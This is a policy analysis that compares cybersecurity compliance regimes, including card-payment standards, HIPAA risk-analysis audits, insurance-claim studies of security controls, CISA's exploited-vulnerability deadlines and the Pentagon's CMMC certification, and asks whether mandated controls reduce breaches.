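Most merchants tended to upgrade their security only as the annual check approached, according to Firstpost's *80% of global retailers fall short on card data security compliance*, a report on Verizon's 2015 findings. Wade Baker, then Verizon's director of risk intelligence, told Prince that companies "suck in their gut for inspection" and then exhale. Baker still thought the yearly effort was worthwhile because security would otherwise keep eroding.

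A control can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. In Verizon's example, a firm keeps card data on a separate part of its network. Then someone installs a new Wi-Fi router or connects a new branch, and the card data is no longer separate, even though the firm's policy hasn't changed and it passed its last assessment. An engineer at an AI company could reconnect an isolated test machine to the internet just as easily.

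Firms are worst at keeping up regular testing, which is how they would discover their other lapses. It ranked last of the twelve requirements in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, only 47.6% of organisations met it in full, and more than a quarter lacked a complete inventory of the systems they were supposed to protect.

Verizon attributes some of this to a gap in version 3.2.1, which specified the controls but not how to monitor them once in place. Many firms took what Verizon calls a "fire and forget" approach. In Verizon's 2018 survey of about 55 organisations, only 18% measured their controls across the whole environment more often than the standard required.

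Leach recommends automation, such as software that raises an alarm when someone swaps a router and card data starts to flow elsewhere. This should work well for firewall rules, missing patches and network connections, which a computer can check every hour. It is less useful for judging whether an employee needs access to card data. For controls that require such judgment, surprise inspections by someone the firm neither chooses nor pays would probably work better than another scheduled audit.

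## Hospitals: security rules built on each provider's risk analysis

The American security rule for electronic patient records requires a hospital to study its own risks and then decide which protections are reasonable. It sets no deadline for installing critical patches, whereas the payment card standard requires shops to install them within a month.

This rule is the HIPAA Security Rule, named after the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It dates from 2003 and covers health care providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their claims. It also covers their *business associates*, companies such as billing firms that handle patient data for them. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces it. After more than twenty years, it is probably cybersecurity's best test of tailored risk analysis.

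### Required and addressable measures

Every covered organisation must accurately and thoroughly assess the risks to the electronic patient data it holds, then put in place enough security to reduce those risks to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. The rule does not name particular technologies, but it lists some more specific measures and labels each one *required* or *addressable*. Every organisation must carry out the required measures, such as giving each user a unique login name. Each organisation decides whether an addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own circumstances.

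Encryption of stored data is addressable. Suppose a small clinic keeps patient records on six laptops, which its doctors take on home visits. In its risk analysis, the clinic has to consider how likely someone is to steal a laptop and how much harm that would do. It then decides whether encryption is reasonable, given its size, technical ability and budget. If so, it must encrypt the laptops. If not, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable, such as keeping all records on a central server instead of on the laptops.

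Most clinics should decide to encrypt, because modern laptops can do it at little cost. But nobody outside the clinic has to approve its decision. The regulator will normally see the clinic's reasoning only in an audit or after something has gone wrong, whereas a card merchant that uses a compensating control needs an assessor to validate it.

### The federal audits of 2016 and 2017

The Office for Civil Rights audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates in 2016 and 2017. It chose them at random from groups meant to represent the whole industry and left out covered entities it was already investigating, so targeting of suspected violators cannot explain the results.

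The figures come from the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). Auditors rated each organisation from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no serious attempt). The table counts a rating of 1 or 2 as adequate and leaves out organisations to which a duty did not apply.

| Duty | Organisations rated | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse security risks (covered entities) | 63 | 14% |
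| Analyse security risks (business associates) | 41 | 17% |
| Manage those risks (covered entities) | 63 | 6% |
| Manage those risks (business associates) | 41 | 12% |
| Post the privacy notice prominently online | 100 | 75% |
| Tell patients about a breach on time | 96 | 76% |
| Include everything required in the privacy notice | 103 | 35% |
| Include everything required in a breach notice | 98 | 30% |
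| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 11% |

Only about one organisation in seven had done an adequate risk analysis, even though the rest of the rule depends on it. Compliance with the fixed duties in the table was mixed. Organisations mostly met simple ones, such as posting a notice, but two-thirds left required content out of it, although the regulator publishes a model they can copy. So some of the failure on risk analysis probably reflects poor compliance in general.

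These were also desk audits, in which each organisation had ten working days to upload its documents and the auditors did not test its computers. A clinic with sound security and poor paperwork would have failed. Of the 56 organisations that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood either the law or the request for documents.

However, many of the documents were so poor that a misunderstanding hardly excuses them. Some organisations sent irrelevant papers, including one about patients' prescription coverage. Others sent template policy manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Even organisations that had identified their risks did not always act. For example, some had planned to introduce encryption but never did, or took too long.

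### Small providers and limited oversight

The audits are better evidence about doctors' offices than about hospitals, because 83 of the 150 providers in the full sample were practitioners and only 25 were hospitals. Another 27 were pharmacies. Many organisations paid an outside firm to do or manage their risk analysis, but those firms often failed to meet the requirements too. Other organisations wrongly assumed that buying a security product would satisfy the whole rule.

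Many providers do the bare minimum for HIPAA because they cannot pay for better security without taking money from other essential work, according to For The Record, a health care trade magazine. But small providers can improve their risk analyses. One submitted an inadequate analysis from 2010, a much better one from 2013 and a detailed one from 2015.

A 2009 law requires HHS to audit compliance periodically. The Office for Civil Rights made comprehensive site visits in 2012 and also found problems with risk analysis. It used the next round partly to test whether desk audits would be useful and cost-effective, and it published that round's results three years after the round ended. Most providers can therefore expect to go years without an outsider reading their analysis.

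Enforcement often begins only after an attack. *HHS' Office for Civil Rights Settles Ransomware Investigation with Health Plan* (2026) describes one such case, involving the benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts. Mitch and colleagues found that firms' security has more gaps under regimes with weak verification or enforcement. Tailored analysis is especially vulnerable to this problem because an inspector has to judge the quality of the reasoning as well as check for the safeguard.

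### Compliance at mature and immature hospitals

Documents alone cannot show whether compliance prevents breaches. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied this question at 243 hospitals, separating those with mature security operations from those without. Because a breach might also change how compliant a hospital is, or believes it is, they used simultaneous equations to estimate the effects in both directions together.

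Compliance significantly improved actual security at immature hospitals but had no effect on it at mature ones. Breaches lowered compliance at mature hospitals and had no effect on it at immature ones. Kwon and Johnson infer that mature hospitals are more likely to pursue security for its own sake, and immature ones to be trying to satisfy the rules. This makes sense, since a hospital that already encrypts its laptops because it worries about theft gains little when a regulator asks for encryption.

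The study's main weakness is that it measured *perceived* compliance. An earlier study, *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011), relied on survey answers from senior IT managers. Such managers can be wrong about their own hospitals, and the federal audits suggest that many organisations do not understand what the rule requires.

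The result for mature hospitals is also the less certain of the two. If nearly all of them rated themselves compliant, a real benefit would be hard to detect because there would be few non-compliant hospitals to compare them with.

The study also did not compare a fixed list with tailored analysis. HIPAA relies on tailored analysis, so the finding is evidence that outside pressure helps weak hospitals, whatever form the rule takes. *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*, a summary of the research by the security company Kroll, offers some support for tailoring. It reports that hospitals that kept a security plan and updated it regularly got far more from their spending, because they could direct it at their own needs.

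### Breaches after certification

A later study used a stronger design. The federal government had begun paying hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they attested to "meaningful use" of them. The requirements included carrying out or reviewing a security risk analysis.

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of these standards with similar hospitals that had not. They then compared how breaches changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose breaches fell from 10 to 6 per thousand hospitals after attestation, and from 10 to 9 in the matched group over the same period. The estimated effect would be a reduction of three per thousand, since one of the four would probably have disappeared anyway. (These numbers are made up.)

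The actual effect depended on the kind of breach:

| Kind of breach | Short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement the next year |
| Internal and accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal and malicious | No link found | No link found |

Hospitals may have made a special effort to qualify and then eased off, much as card merchants do around their annual assessments. That would explain why protection against outsiders improved early but did not improve further the next year. Attackers may also have adapted. The temporary rise in accidents could have come from staff learning a new records system, or from better monitoring that revealed mistakes hospitals had previously missed.

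Unlike the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials, this method controls for lasting differences between hospitals. But hospitals that attested may already have been improving faster than the others, and attestation went along with adopting electronic records, so the study does not isolate the effect of the security requirements.

Those requirements were also narrow. The federal auditors found that organisations often submitted the risk analysis they had done for this programme as proof of HIPAA compliance, though it covered only patient data in the certified records system.

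### Symbolic adoption

A hospital can install security software and barely use it. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues call this *symbolic adoption*, which means taking up a practice to appear legitimate without making it part of daily work. In *substantive adoption*, the practice becomes part of the organisation's routines. Block compared a symbolic adopter to a homeowner who buys an alarm, puts the company's sign on the lawn and never turns the alarm on (University of Alberta, *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well*, 2018).

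The study followed American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, with about 4,000 in the first year and 5,900 in the last. Angst and colleagues counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital used, from firewalls to fingerprint scanners, and compared the counts with publicly reported breaches. Hospitals with more of the technologies had more breaches, contrary to what the researchers expected. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach.

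Angst and colleagues tested whether the results could be explained by hospitals buying technology after a breach. They shifted the years, for example using technology in 2005 to predict breaches in 2006, and the results barely changed. They suggest that hospitals known for advanced security may attract hackers. Hospitals with more technology may also have more data worth stealing, or be better at noticing a theft.

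Angst and colleagues had no direct measure of how seriously each hospital used its technology, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. They interpreted the group with steeply rising risk as symbolic adopters. Hospitals that were small, old, for-profit or faith-based were more likely to be in this group, as were those in small hospital chains and those slower to adopt new technology. Teaching hospitals were less likely to be in it, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

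By 2013, the model's estimated yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. Only about 2% of all hospitals had a recorded breach that year, so this group cannot have included much more than 5% of hospitals.

The evidence for symbolic adoption is weaker than the name suggests. The model formed the groups from breach patterns, so one group would be expected to have more breaches, and nobody checked whether that group's hospitals were neglecting their technology. Substantive adopters did not clearly benefit from buying more technology either. In the published coefficients, more technology went with higher odds of a breach in that group throughout the period.

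Another problem is that the study counted a breach at a hospital chain once for every hospital in the chain, so its total of 938 includes some incidents many times. For 2005 to 2010, this method gave 515 affected hospitals, whereas Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in the same databases for a different study. A single incident at a large chain could have moved many hospitals into the same group.

Symbolic adoption probably does happen, but the better evidence for it comes from the federal auditors, who saw the unused template manuals for themselves.

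### Weak and strong organisations

Reporting bias makes it hard to compare weak and strong hospitals, since the strong ones probably discover more of their breaches. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one breach in ten becomes known. Public records also change over time. The study's main source began listing breaches in 2005, with nine that year and 202 the next.

The result for immature hospitals is less vulnerable to this problem, because it comes from comparing immature hospitals with one another. If compliance also helps a hospital detect breaches, the true benefit may be larger than the study found.

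A required minimum probably helps weak organisations most, because they respond to outside pressure and most of the organisations in the federal audits had not adequately done the risk analysis that is supposed to guide their choices. A rule requiring the small clinic to encrypt its laptops would remove one decision that it might get wrong, but someone would still have to check that the clinic used the encryption properly. Buying more products is a poor substitute, judging by the results from Angst and colleagues.

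A fixed minimum probably adds little security at hospitals whose security is already strong, and it costs them little where they already have the required measure. The expensive cases are likely to involve unusual equipment, such as an old scanner that cannot encrypt its data, and a sensible rule would allow exceptions for these. These conclusions are partly guesses, because every hospital in these studies was subject to the same flexible rule and none of the studies compared it with a fixed minimum.

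### The proposal to abolish addressable measures

In January 2025, HHS proposed to make all the listed measures mandatory, with limited exceptions. One reason was that some organisations were treating "addressable" as "optional". McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* lists other proposed changes, including stronger requirements for encryption and multi-factor login, and an inventory of each organisation's technology. Business associates would have to verify in writing every year that they had certain technical safeguards. Organisations would still have to analyse their own risks, so the rule would combine baseline safeguards with organisation-specific risk analysis.

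HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. Cost was a major objection. Paubox's *HHS regulatory agenda sets 2026 timeline for HIPAA updates* reports calls for HHS to withdraw the proposal because of compliance costs, which the government estimated at about $9 billion in the first year. This is a serious concern for small providers, which would have the most to install and the least money to pay for it.

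Makers of electronic health record systems complained instead that parts of the proposal were too vague. It would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow the recommendations of a current "authoritative source", but it doesn't name the standards or the source. The EHR Association argues in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that organisations would have to guess what compliance means and that enforcement would be uneven. A mandatory measure would also give small clinics much less help if they still had to work out what it required. HHS already names specific NIST publications in its guidance on breach notification, so it could presumably do the same here.

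The proposal was still pending in November 2026. HHS had planned to take final action that May, but has moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm expects HHS to adopt only some of the changes, probably the less controversial ones that would reduce risk most. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* suggests that the new administration may be reviewing or narrowing the proposal. The existing rule, including its addressable category, remains in force.

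Even July 2027 may be optimistic. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reports that HHS took almost six years to finalise changes to a separate rule on patient privacy. At that pace, the new security rule would arrive around the end of 2030, and any technical details fixed in its text in 2025 could be badly out of date. The EHR Association wants the rule to refer to guidance that HHS can update separately. This would work only if HHS keeps the guidance current, but the programme the association favours has published nothing new since 2024.

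## Insurance and network data: which controls go with fewer breaches

Specialists' opinions are of little help in choosing which safeguards to make mandatory. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, asked 30 security professionals to rate 20 widely recommended controls, and a majority rated every one of them effective or very effective. Their votes for the best and worst controls were too scattered to produce a ranking.

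Insurance claims and network scans are a better guide because they link controls to real incidents. Woods and Seymour relied heavily on these data in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, which ranks controls across 18 studies.

### How the review ranked controls

Woods and Seymour included a study only if it met three conditions:

1. Its data came from real systems exposed to real attackers.
2. It tested security controls, procedures or technologies.
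3. It measured an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, so a test of whether antivirus software detects a certain virus would not count.

The first condition rules out the test of Cyber Essentials against 200 vulnerabilities, because nobody attacked the four businesses in it. Woods and Seymour also excluded studies from before 2017, since the rise of ransomware may have made them obsolete.

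The 18 studies contained 128 variables, each with a number for its link to security outcomes. The studies used different statistics, and even controls with the same name differed. For instance, one study asked firms a general question about "hardening", while another counted open network ports. Woods and Seymour therefore grouped similar variables and looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies, instead of averaging the numbers into one estimate per control, as a medical review might do for treatments. Their ranking can help a firm choose which control to install first, but it doesn't estimate how many breaches that control would prevent.

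### Exposed systems first, patching second

The top-ranked measures reduce an organisation's *attack surface*, meaning the systems and services an attacker can reach. Typical steps are closing unused network ports and switching off risky services.

Part of this result reflects company size. In a study of web hosting companies by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, the number of internet addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A hosting company cannot cut its number of domains without losing customers, so a rule could target only the part of the attack surface that a firm can do without.

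Patching speed came second. It was the best technical predictor of claims in a study by the broker Gallagher Re, and the second-best predictor in two studies that compared network scans with claims. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

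The choice of supplier may matter too. Coalition's customers were three times as likely to make a claim if they had internet-facing devices from Fortinet, which makes remote-access products. Woods and Seymour think this kind of correlation is too uncertain to justify a regulator endorsing or warning against a particular product.

### Marsh's claim ratios

The most detailed comparison of individual controls comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matches organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims from the year ending in November 2021. It also counts incidents that clients reported but that caused no insured loss.

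For each control, Marsh divided the claim rate among firms without it by the claim rate among firms with it. A ratio of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to claim, and a ratio of 1 means that both groups were equally likely to claim. Marsh explained its method, but nobody has explained the method behind the 92% claims figure for Cyber Essentials.

| Control | Ratio | Firms that had it |
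|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Privileged access management: limits on administrator rights | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly phishing tests for staff | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Multi-factor login, all three kinds asked about | 1.44 | Not given |

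The figure for hardening depends on the 4% of firms that lacked it. In a hypothetical sample of 2,000 firms, that would be 80 firms. If 10 of them made a claim, compared with 43 of the other 1,920, their claim rate would be 5.58 times as high. If only six of them did, it would be about 3.3 times as high.

The question about hardening was whether a firm's tools "enforce and redeploy" settings, so that a change someone makes by mistake does not last. This kind of automatic upkeep would help card merchants whose controls lapse between assessments.

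The target for patching critical flaws oddly has a lower ratio than the target for high-severity flaws, which are less dangerous. This could be a selection effect, because only 24% of firms aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week, and those firms were probably unusually careful. Firms also reported their targets, which they may have missed. Marsh tested each control in isolation, so its analysis doesn't separate the effect of a control from the effect of being a careful firm.

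### Multi-factor login for accounts and for firms

Multi-factor login came last of the eleven controls in Marsh's comparison, although it did very well in other studies. Microsoft researchers found that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise for an individual account by 99%. At Google, prompts on a user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks.

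Marsh attributes this result to incomplete coverage, since an intruder needs only one unprotected account. Taken separately, the three kinds of multi-factor login had ratios of 1.25 for remote access, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for sensitive data. The ratio reached 1.44 only for firms with all three. But incomplete coverage should at worst make a control useless, which would give a ratio of 1. A ratio of 0.84 means that firms with the control were about 19% more likely to claim. This suggests chance or confounding, since firms that attract more attacks may also be more inclined to protect their sensitive data.

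Woods and Seymour suggest that the attackers may also differ. Marsh tends to work with large organisations, whose attackers may have the resources to get past a second login step, for example by taking over an employee's phone number to receive the login codes.

A simpler explanation, which they do not discuss, is that the two figures measure different things. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that stolen logins cause 30 of every 100 claims and other routes, such as unpatched software, cause the remaining 70. Multi-factor login that stops 99% of the first group would leave 70.3 claims, giving a ratio of 100/70.3, or 1.42. So a control can stop nearly all the attacks it targets and still have a modest effect on total claims. That would make it a good candidate for a required minimum, as long as the minimum includes other controls.

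### The argument against mandating named controls

Woods and Seymour draw a strong conclusion from all this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The two best predictors, attack surface and patching speed, reflect how well administrators do a continuing job.
2. Multi-factor login works very well on single accounts but loses much of its effect across a whole firm, possibly because firms introduce it inconsistently.
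3. So the way a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has adopted it.
4. Mandating specific controls is therefore unlikely to reduce risk. Governments should help firms to run their controls well and make decisions based on risk.

The second step is doubtful if the arithmetic above is even partly right. The fourth does not follow from the third, because a rule can require a control and also specify how to implement it. The payment card standard, for example, already sets a deadline for critical patches. None of the results Woods and Seymour report compares firms under a mandate with similar firms outside it, so the review offers little evidence that mandates fail. Their conclusion is also softer than their abstract, since it accepts mandates that steer firms towards secure processes and outcomes.

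Woods and Seymour, who wrote *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, both had ties to the insurance industry. The byline lists Seymour at Coalition, and Woods at both Coalition and the University of Edinburgh. The paper declares no conflict of interest, although Coalition's own claims report is among the 18 studies. Still, the findings have no obvious commercial slant. Woods and Seymour point out that an IT team can take the steps that came out best using free public guidance.

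### Six basic controls at Israeli firms

One of the 18 studies seems to contradict the argument against mandates. Gandal, Moore and colleagues estimated in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that adopting six basic controls cuts the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six were a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

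The data came from a mandatory official survey of Israeli firms. In the raw figures, firms with more controls had more incidents, partly because firms buy security after an attack. To correct for this, Gandal and colleagues used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether firms adopt the controls but should not affect incidents in any other way. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented a 2017 government security directive, and they limited the analysis to the 993 firms that knew of the directive.

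After adjusting for size, industry and similar factors, firms that had implemented the directive were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six controls and about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. If the controls account for the whole difference in incidents, having all six lowers the chance of reporting one by 5.8/15.4, or about 38 percentage points, from 80% to 42%.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a drop of about 81 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The 80% starting point applies only to the riskiest firms, such as large companies with high revenue that sell online. For a small firm with none of the risk factors, the same model predicts a 26% chance of an incident without the six controls and an impossible −12% with them, so the 38-point drop cannot hold for every firm. "Incident" also includes failed attacks that a security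 team had to handle, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm.

Among firms that had all six controls, 47% of those that had fully implemented the directive had an incident, against 65% of the rest. Gandal and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, since the other firms may have added the controls only after an attack. But they also describe the firms that fully implemented the directive as more vigilant, and vigilant firms probably run their controls better. If so, the method's estimate of the controls' benefit includes some of the benefit of careful management, and the gap supports Woods and Seymour's view that implementation matters.

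The Israeli result is still some evidence for requiring a set of basic safeguards. Two of the six items, keeping systems updated and retiring unsupported software, are maintenance, so a short list can cover upkeep as well as purchases.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that purchases alone are a poor guide to breach risk. It matched 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size and industry. In 2018, the future victims had an average of 2.43 security products and the others had 2.46. By 2022, the victims had 6.51 and the others 5.11. The victims had also expanded into significantly more categories of security product. A researcher looking only at the 2022 data might therefore have concluded that having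 more security products makes an attack more likely.

### Newer data on coverage and quality

When Marsh repeated its analysis in 2025, most of the firms in its data had the main controls, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Between 90% and 100% had multi-factor login, and the share with a target for patching critical flaws had risen from 53% to 89%. Firms now differed mainly in how well they used their controls.

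Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of computers covered by software that detects and responds to attacks was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Multi-factor login that resists phishing was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than weaker kinds, and regular practice drills with a 13% lower likelihood of a serious incident.

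These are also correlations, and the effects are small compared with the ratios from 2023. But on balance they weaken the case against mandates, because a regulator could easily require detection software on every laptop or phishing-resistant login on every account, and an inspector could check both.

The new ranking partly agrees with Woods and Seymour. Hardening is still first, followed by detection software, monitoring, staff training and incident response. (Marsh McLennan's press release originally left out hardening and put incident response fourth.) Patching is not in the top five, but Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that more frequent patching still went with better outcomes. Severity scores alone were a weak guide. A control can also fall in such a ranking because nearly everyone has adopted it, even if it is as useful as before.

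Data on how intruders get in suggest that patching has become more important. *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that attackers exploited software flaws in 31% of incidents and used stolen passwords in 13%. Organisations had fully fixed 26% of critical flaws. Wider use of multi-factor login may be one reason the share for stolen passwords was low.

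### A shared list of exploited vulnerabilities

Woods and Seymour point out that requiring firms to patch every flaw within a set number of days would be wasteful, since attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known flaws. Limiting the rule to severe flaws helps less than one might expect, because the usual severity score poorly predicts which flaws attackers will use.

But few firms can find out for themselves what attackers are exploiting. In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA lists a flaw if it has an official identifier, attackers have used it and a remedy exists, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*. Civilian federal agencies must fix each listed flaw by a deadline, typically within three weeks. CISA does the difficult part of the risk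 analysis once for everybody, so an agency only has to check whether it has the affected software.

Agencies have met the deadlines more often than other organisations, but they still miss many. Bitsight, a company that scans networks from outside, found that organisations fixed only 40% of listed flaws by the deadline on average (Bitsight, 2024). Agencies bound by the rule were 63% more likely than others to meet it. If the others managed about 40%, as The Record reports, agencies met roughly 65% of their deadlines. One agency missed a deadline by more than three months and was breached through that flaw, according to The Register.

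The list also seems to speed up patching at organisations that have no duty to follow it. Organisations took about 175 days to fix a listed flaw, compared with 621 days for an unlisted one. Some of that difference would exist without the list, because flaws under active attack get more attention. None of these figures shows whether the deadlines reduced the number of breaches.

Woods and Seymour present the list as a model of how governments can inform firms without mandating controls, and suggest that it helped patching become the second most effective measure. The dates weaken that suggestion, because one of the main studies behind the ranking used claims up to June 2021, before the list existed, and Marsh's data ended in the month the list began. Agencies with a binding deadline also did better than organisations that only had the information. Agencies may differ in other ways, but the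 comparison favours adding a mandate to the list.

In June 2026, CISA made the rule more precise. Under the 2021 directive, a listed flaw had one deadline for every affected machine. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline by four questions:

- Can the public reach the machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw on the list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

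CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every catalogued flaw, so an agency only has to judge whether its own machine is exposed. It cannot easily misreport this, because CISA (2026) also requires agencies to let it scan their networks and to attest to their exposed addresses every quarter. In this hybrid, the organisation's own analysis covers a single fact that an outsider can check.

In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also look for signs that someone has already exploited it. Other deadlines range from three days to the next system upgrade, according to the security company Tenable. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines, so there is no record of compliance yet. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also notes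 that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

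## Defence contractors and chemical plants: self-certification and outside review

The US Defense Department gave its contractors a fixed list of security controls and accepted their word that they followed it. The Department of Homeland Security let high-risk chemical plants write their own security plans, but its staff reviewed the plans and inspected the sites. The two regimes differed both in how specific the rules were and in how strongly the government verified compliance, which makes them harder to compare than they look.

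### The 2019 audit of defence contractors

Many contractors hold *controlled unclassified information*, which is sensitive but not classified, such as technical data about weapons. Their contracts require them to protect it with the controls in NIST publication SP 800-171. The version now in force has 110 requirements.

In 2018, the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to check whether contractors were complying. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. The auditors excluded 17 because their contracts had expired or they kept no controlled unclassified information on their own networks. They assessed the other nine, plus one firm from an earlier audit. They discuss only a security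 incident at one of these ten, so the counts below are effectively out of nine.

| Weakness | Contractors |
|---|---|
| Poor limits on idle sessions and failed logins | 8 |
| Multi-factor login not enforced | 7 |
| Strong passwords not enforced | 7 |
| Security flaws not fixed in time | 6 |
| Sensitive data on removable media not protected | 6 |
| No proper reports or reviews of system activity | 3 |
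| Access not limited to what each person's job requires | 3 |
| Security flaws not identified | 2 |
| Missing physical security, such as visitor logs | 2 |
| Outside network provider not overseen | 1 |
| Security incidents not tracked | 1 |

The figure for multi-factor login may be too low. According to the detailed findings, two of the nine contractors did not use it on their networks, and the other seven had not put it on every workstation.

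The auditors did not use a statistical sample, so these proportions may not hold for the other 12,000 or so contractors. But the audited firms held 3,374 defence contracts between them, so they were not marginal suppliers. Inside Defense reports that another inspector general audit, of research contractors, also found failures to protect this kind of information.

The auditors may have found some of the weaknesses only because they applied a stricter test than the contractors had agreed to. They wanted passwords of at least 15 characters, and accounts that lock after 15 idle minutes or three failed logins. The department's own technology office objected that federal rules did not allow it to demand these settings. A list of 110 requirements can therefore still leave open important details such as password length.

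At one contractor that did not use multi-factor login, a system administrator called it a financial hardship for small businesses and believed that it was not standard among them. Another firm considered it unnecessary because its building had strong physical security, although that does not stop intrusions over the internet. This second firm had in effect done its own risk analysis and excused itself from a fixed requirement. Nobody had reviewed that decision, because the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying the controls. The offices also did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

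### Outside assessment under CMMC

The department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, in 2019. It largely kept the existing security requirements but changed how contractors had to prove they met them. Firms with only routine contract information would assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. Most firms with controlled unclassified information would eventually need an accredited assessment company to check all 110 security requirements, and government assessors would check the firms with the most sensitive data.

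The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. The second, due on 10 November 2026, would have required outside assessment for about 80,000 firms, according to Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*. In an October 2025 report by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared.

By June 2026, assessors had issued about 1,600 certificates at this level, according to the security vendor PreVeil. That is 2% of the firms that would have needed one. Summit 7, another vendor, still considered the programme ahead of schedule. Its *We Predicted 2026. Here's What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* (2026) forecast 2,600 certificates by the end of 2026, a total the department had not expected until a year later. The programme could be ahead of schedule with so few firms certified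 because the department had planned a slow start.

Industry sources disagreed about what was holding certification back. Experts quoted in Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) wanted thousands of assessors instead of about 100. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* mainly blamed contractors who were not ready. It reported 125 certifications in February 2026, when assessors had capacity for 1,496. The unused capacity supports ISI's explanation for that month, but a rush before the deadline could still have overwhelmed the assessors. Certifying the remaining 78,400 firms would have taken about 52 years at February's pace and more than four years at full capacity.

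On 13 July 2026, the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase. It told its staff to remove the outside-assessment requirements from new and existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The department's reason was that "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

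Part of that cost probably comes from the older rule, which already required contractors to have the 110 controls. A firm that spent heavily to prepare for an assessor may have been installing controls it had previously claimed to have. Suspending the assessments saves the assessor's fee, but it saves the cost of the controls only if firms continue to neglect them.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defended the pause, arguing that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that a check at one point in time cannot keep up with attackers. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that Davies also faulted CMMC for ignoring manufacturing-line machinery. The complaint about timing is reasonable, given how often card merchants let controls lapse between assessments, but the pause does not fix the problem, because a self-assessment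 is also a check at one point in time, and a less reliable one. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, contractors with controlled unclassified information now assess themselves every three years and affirm their compliance annually, and the government assesses selected firms.

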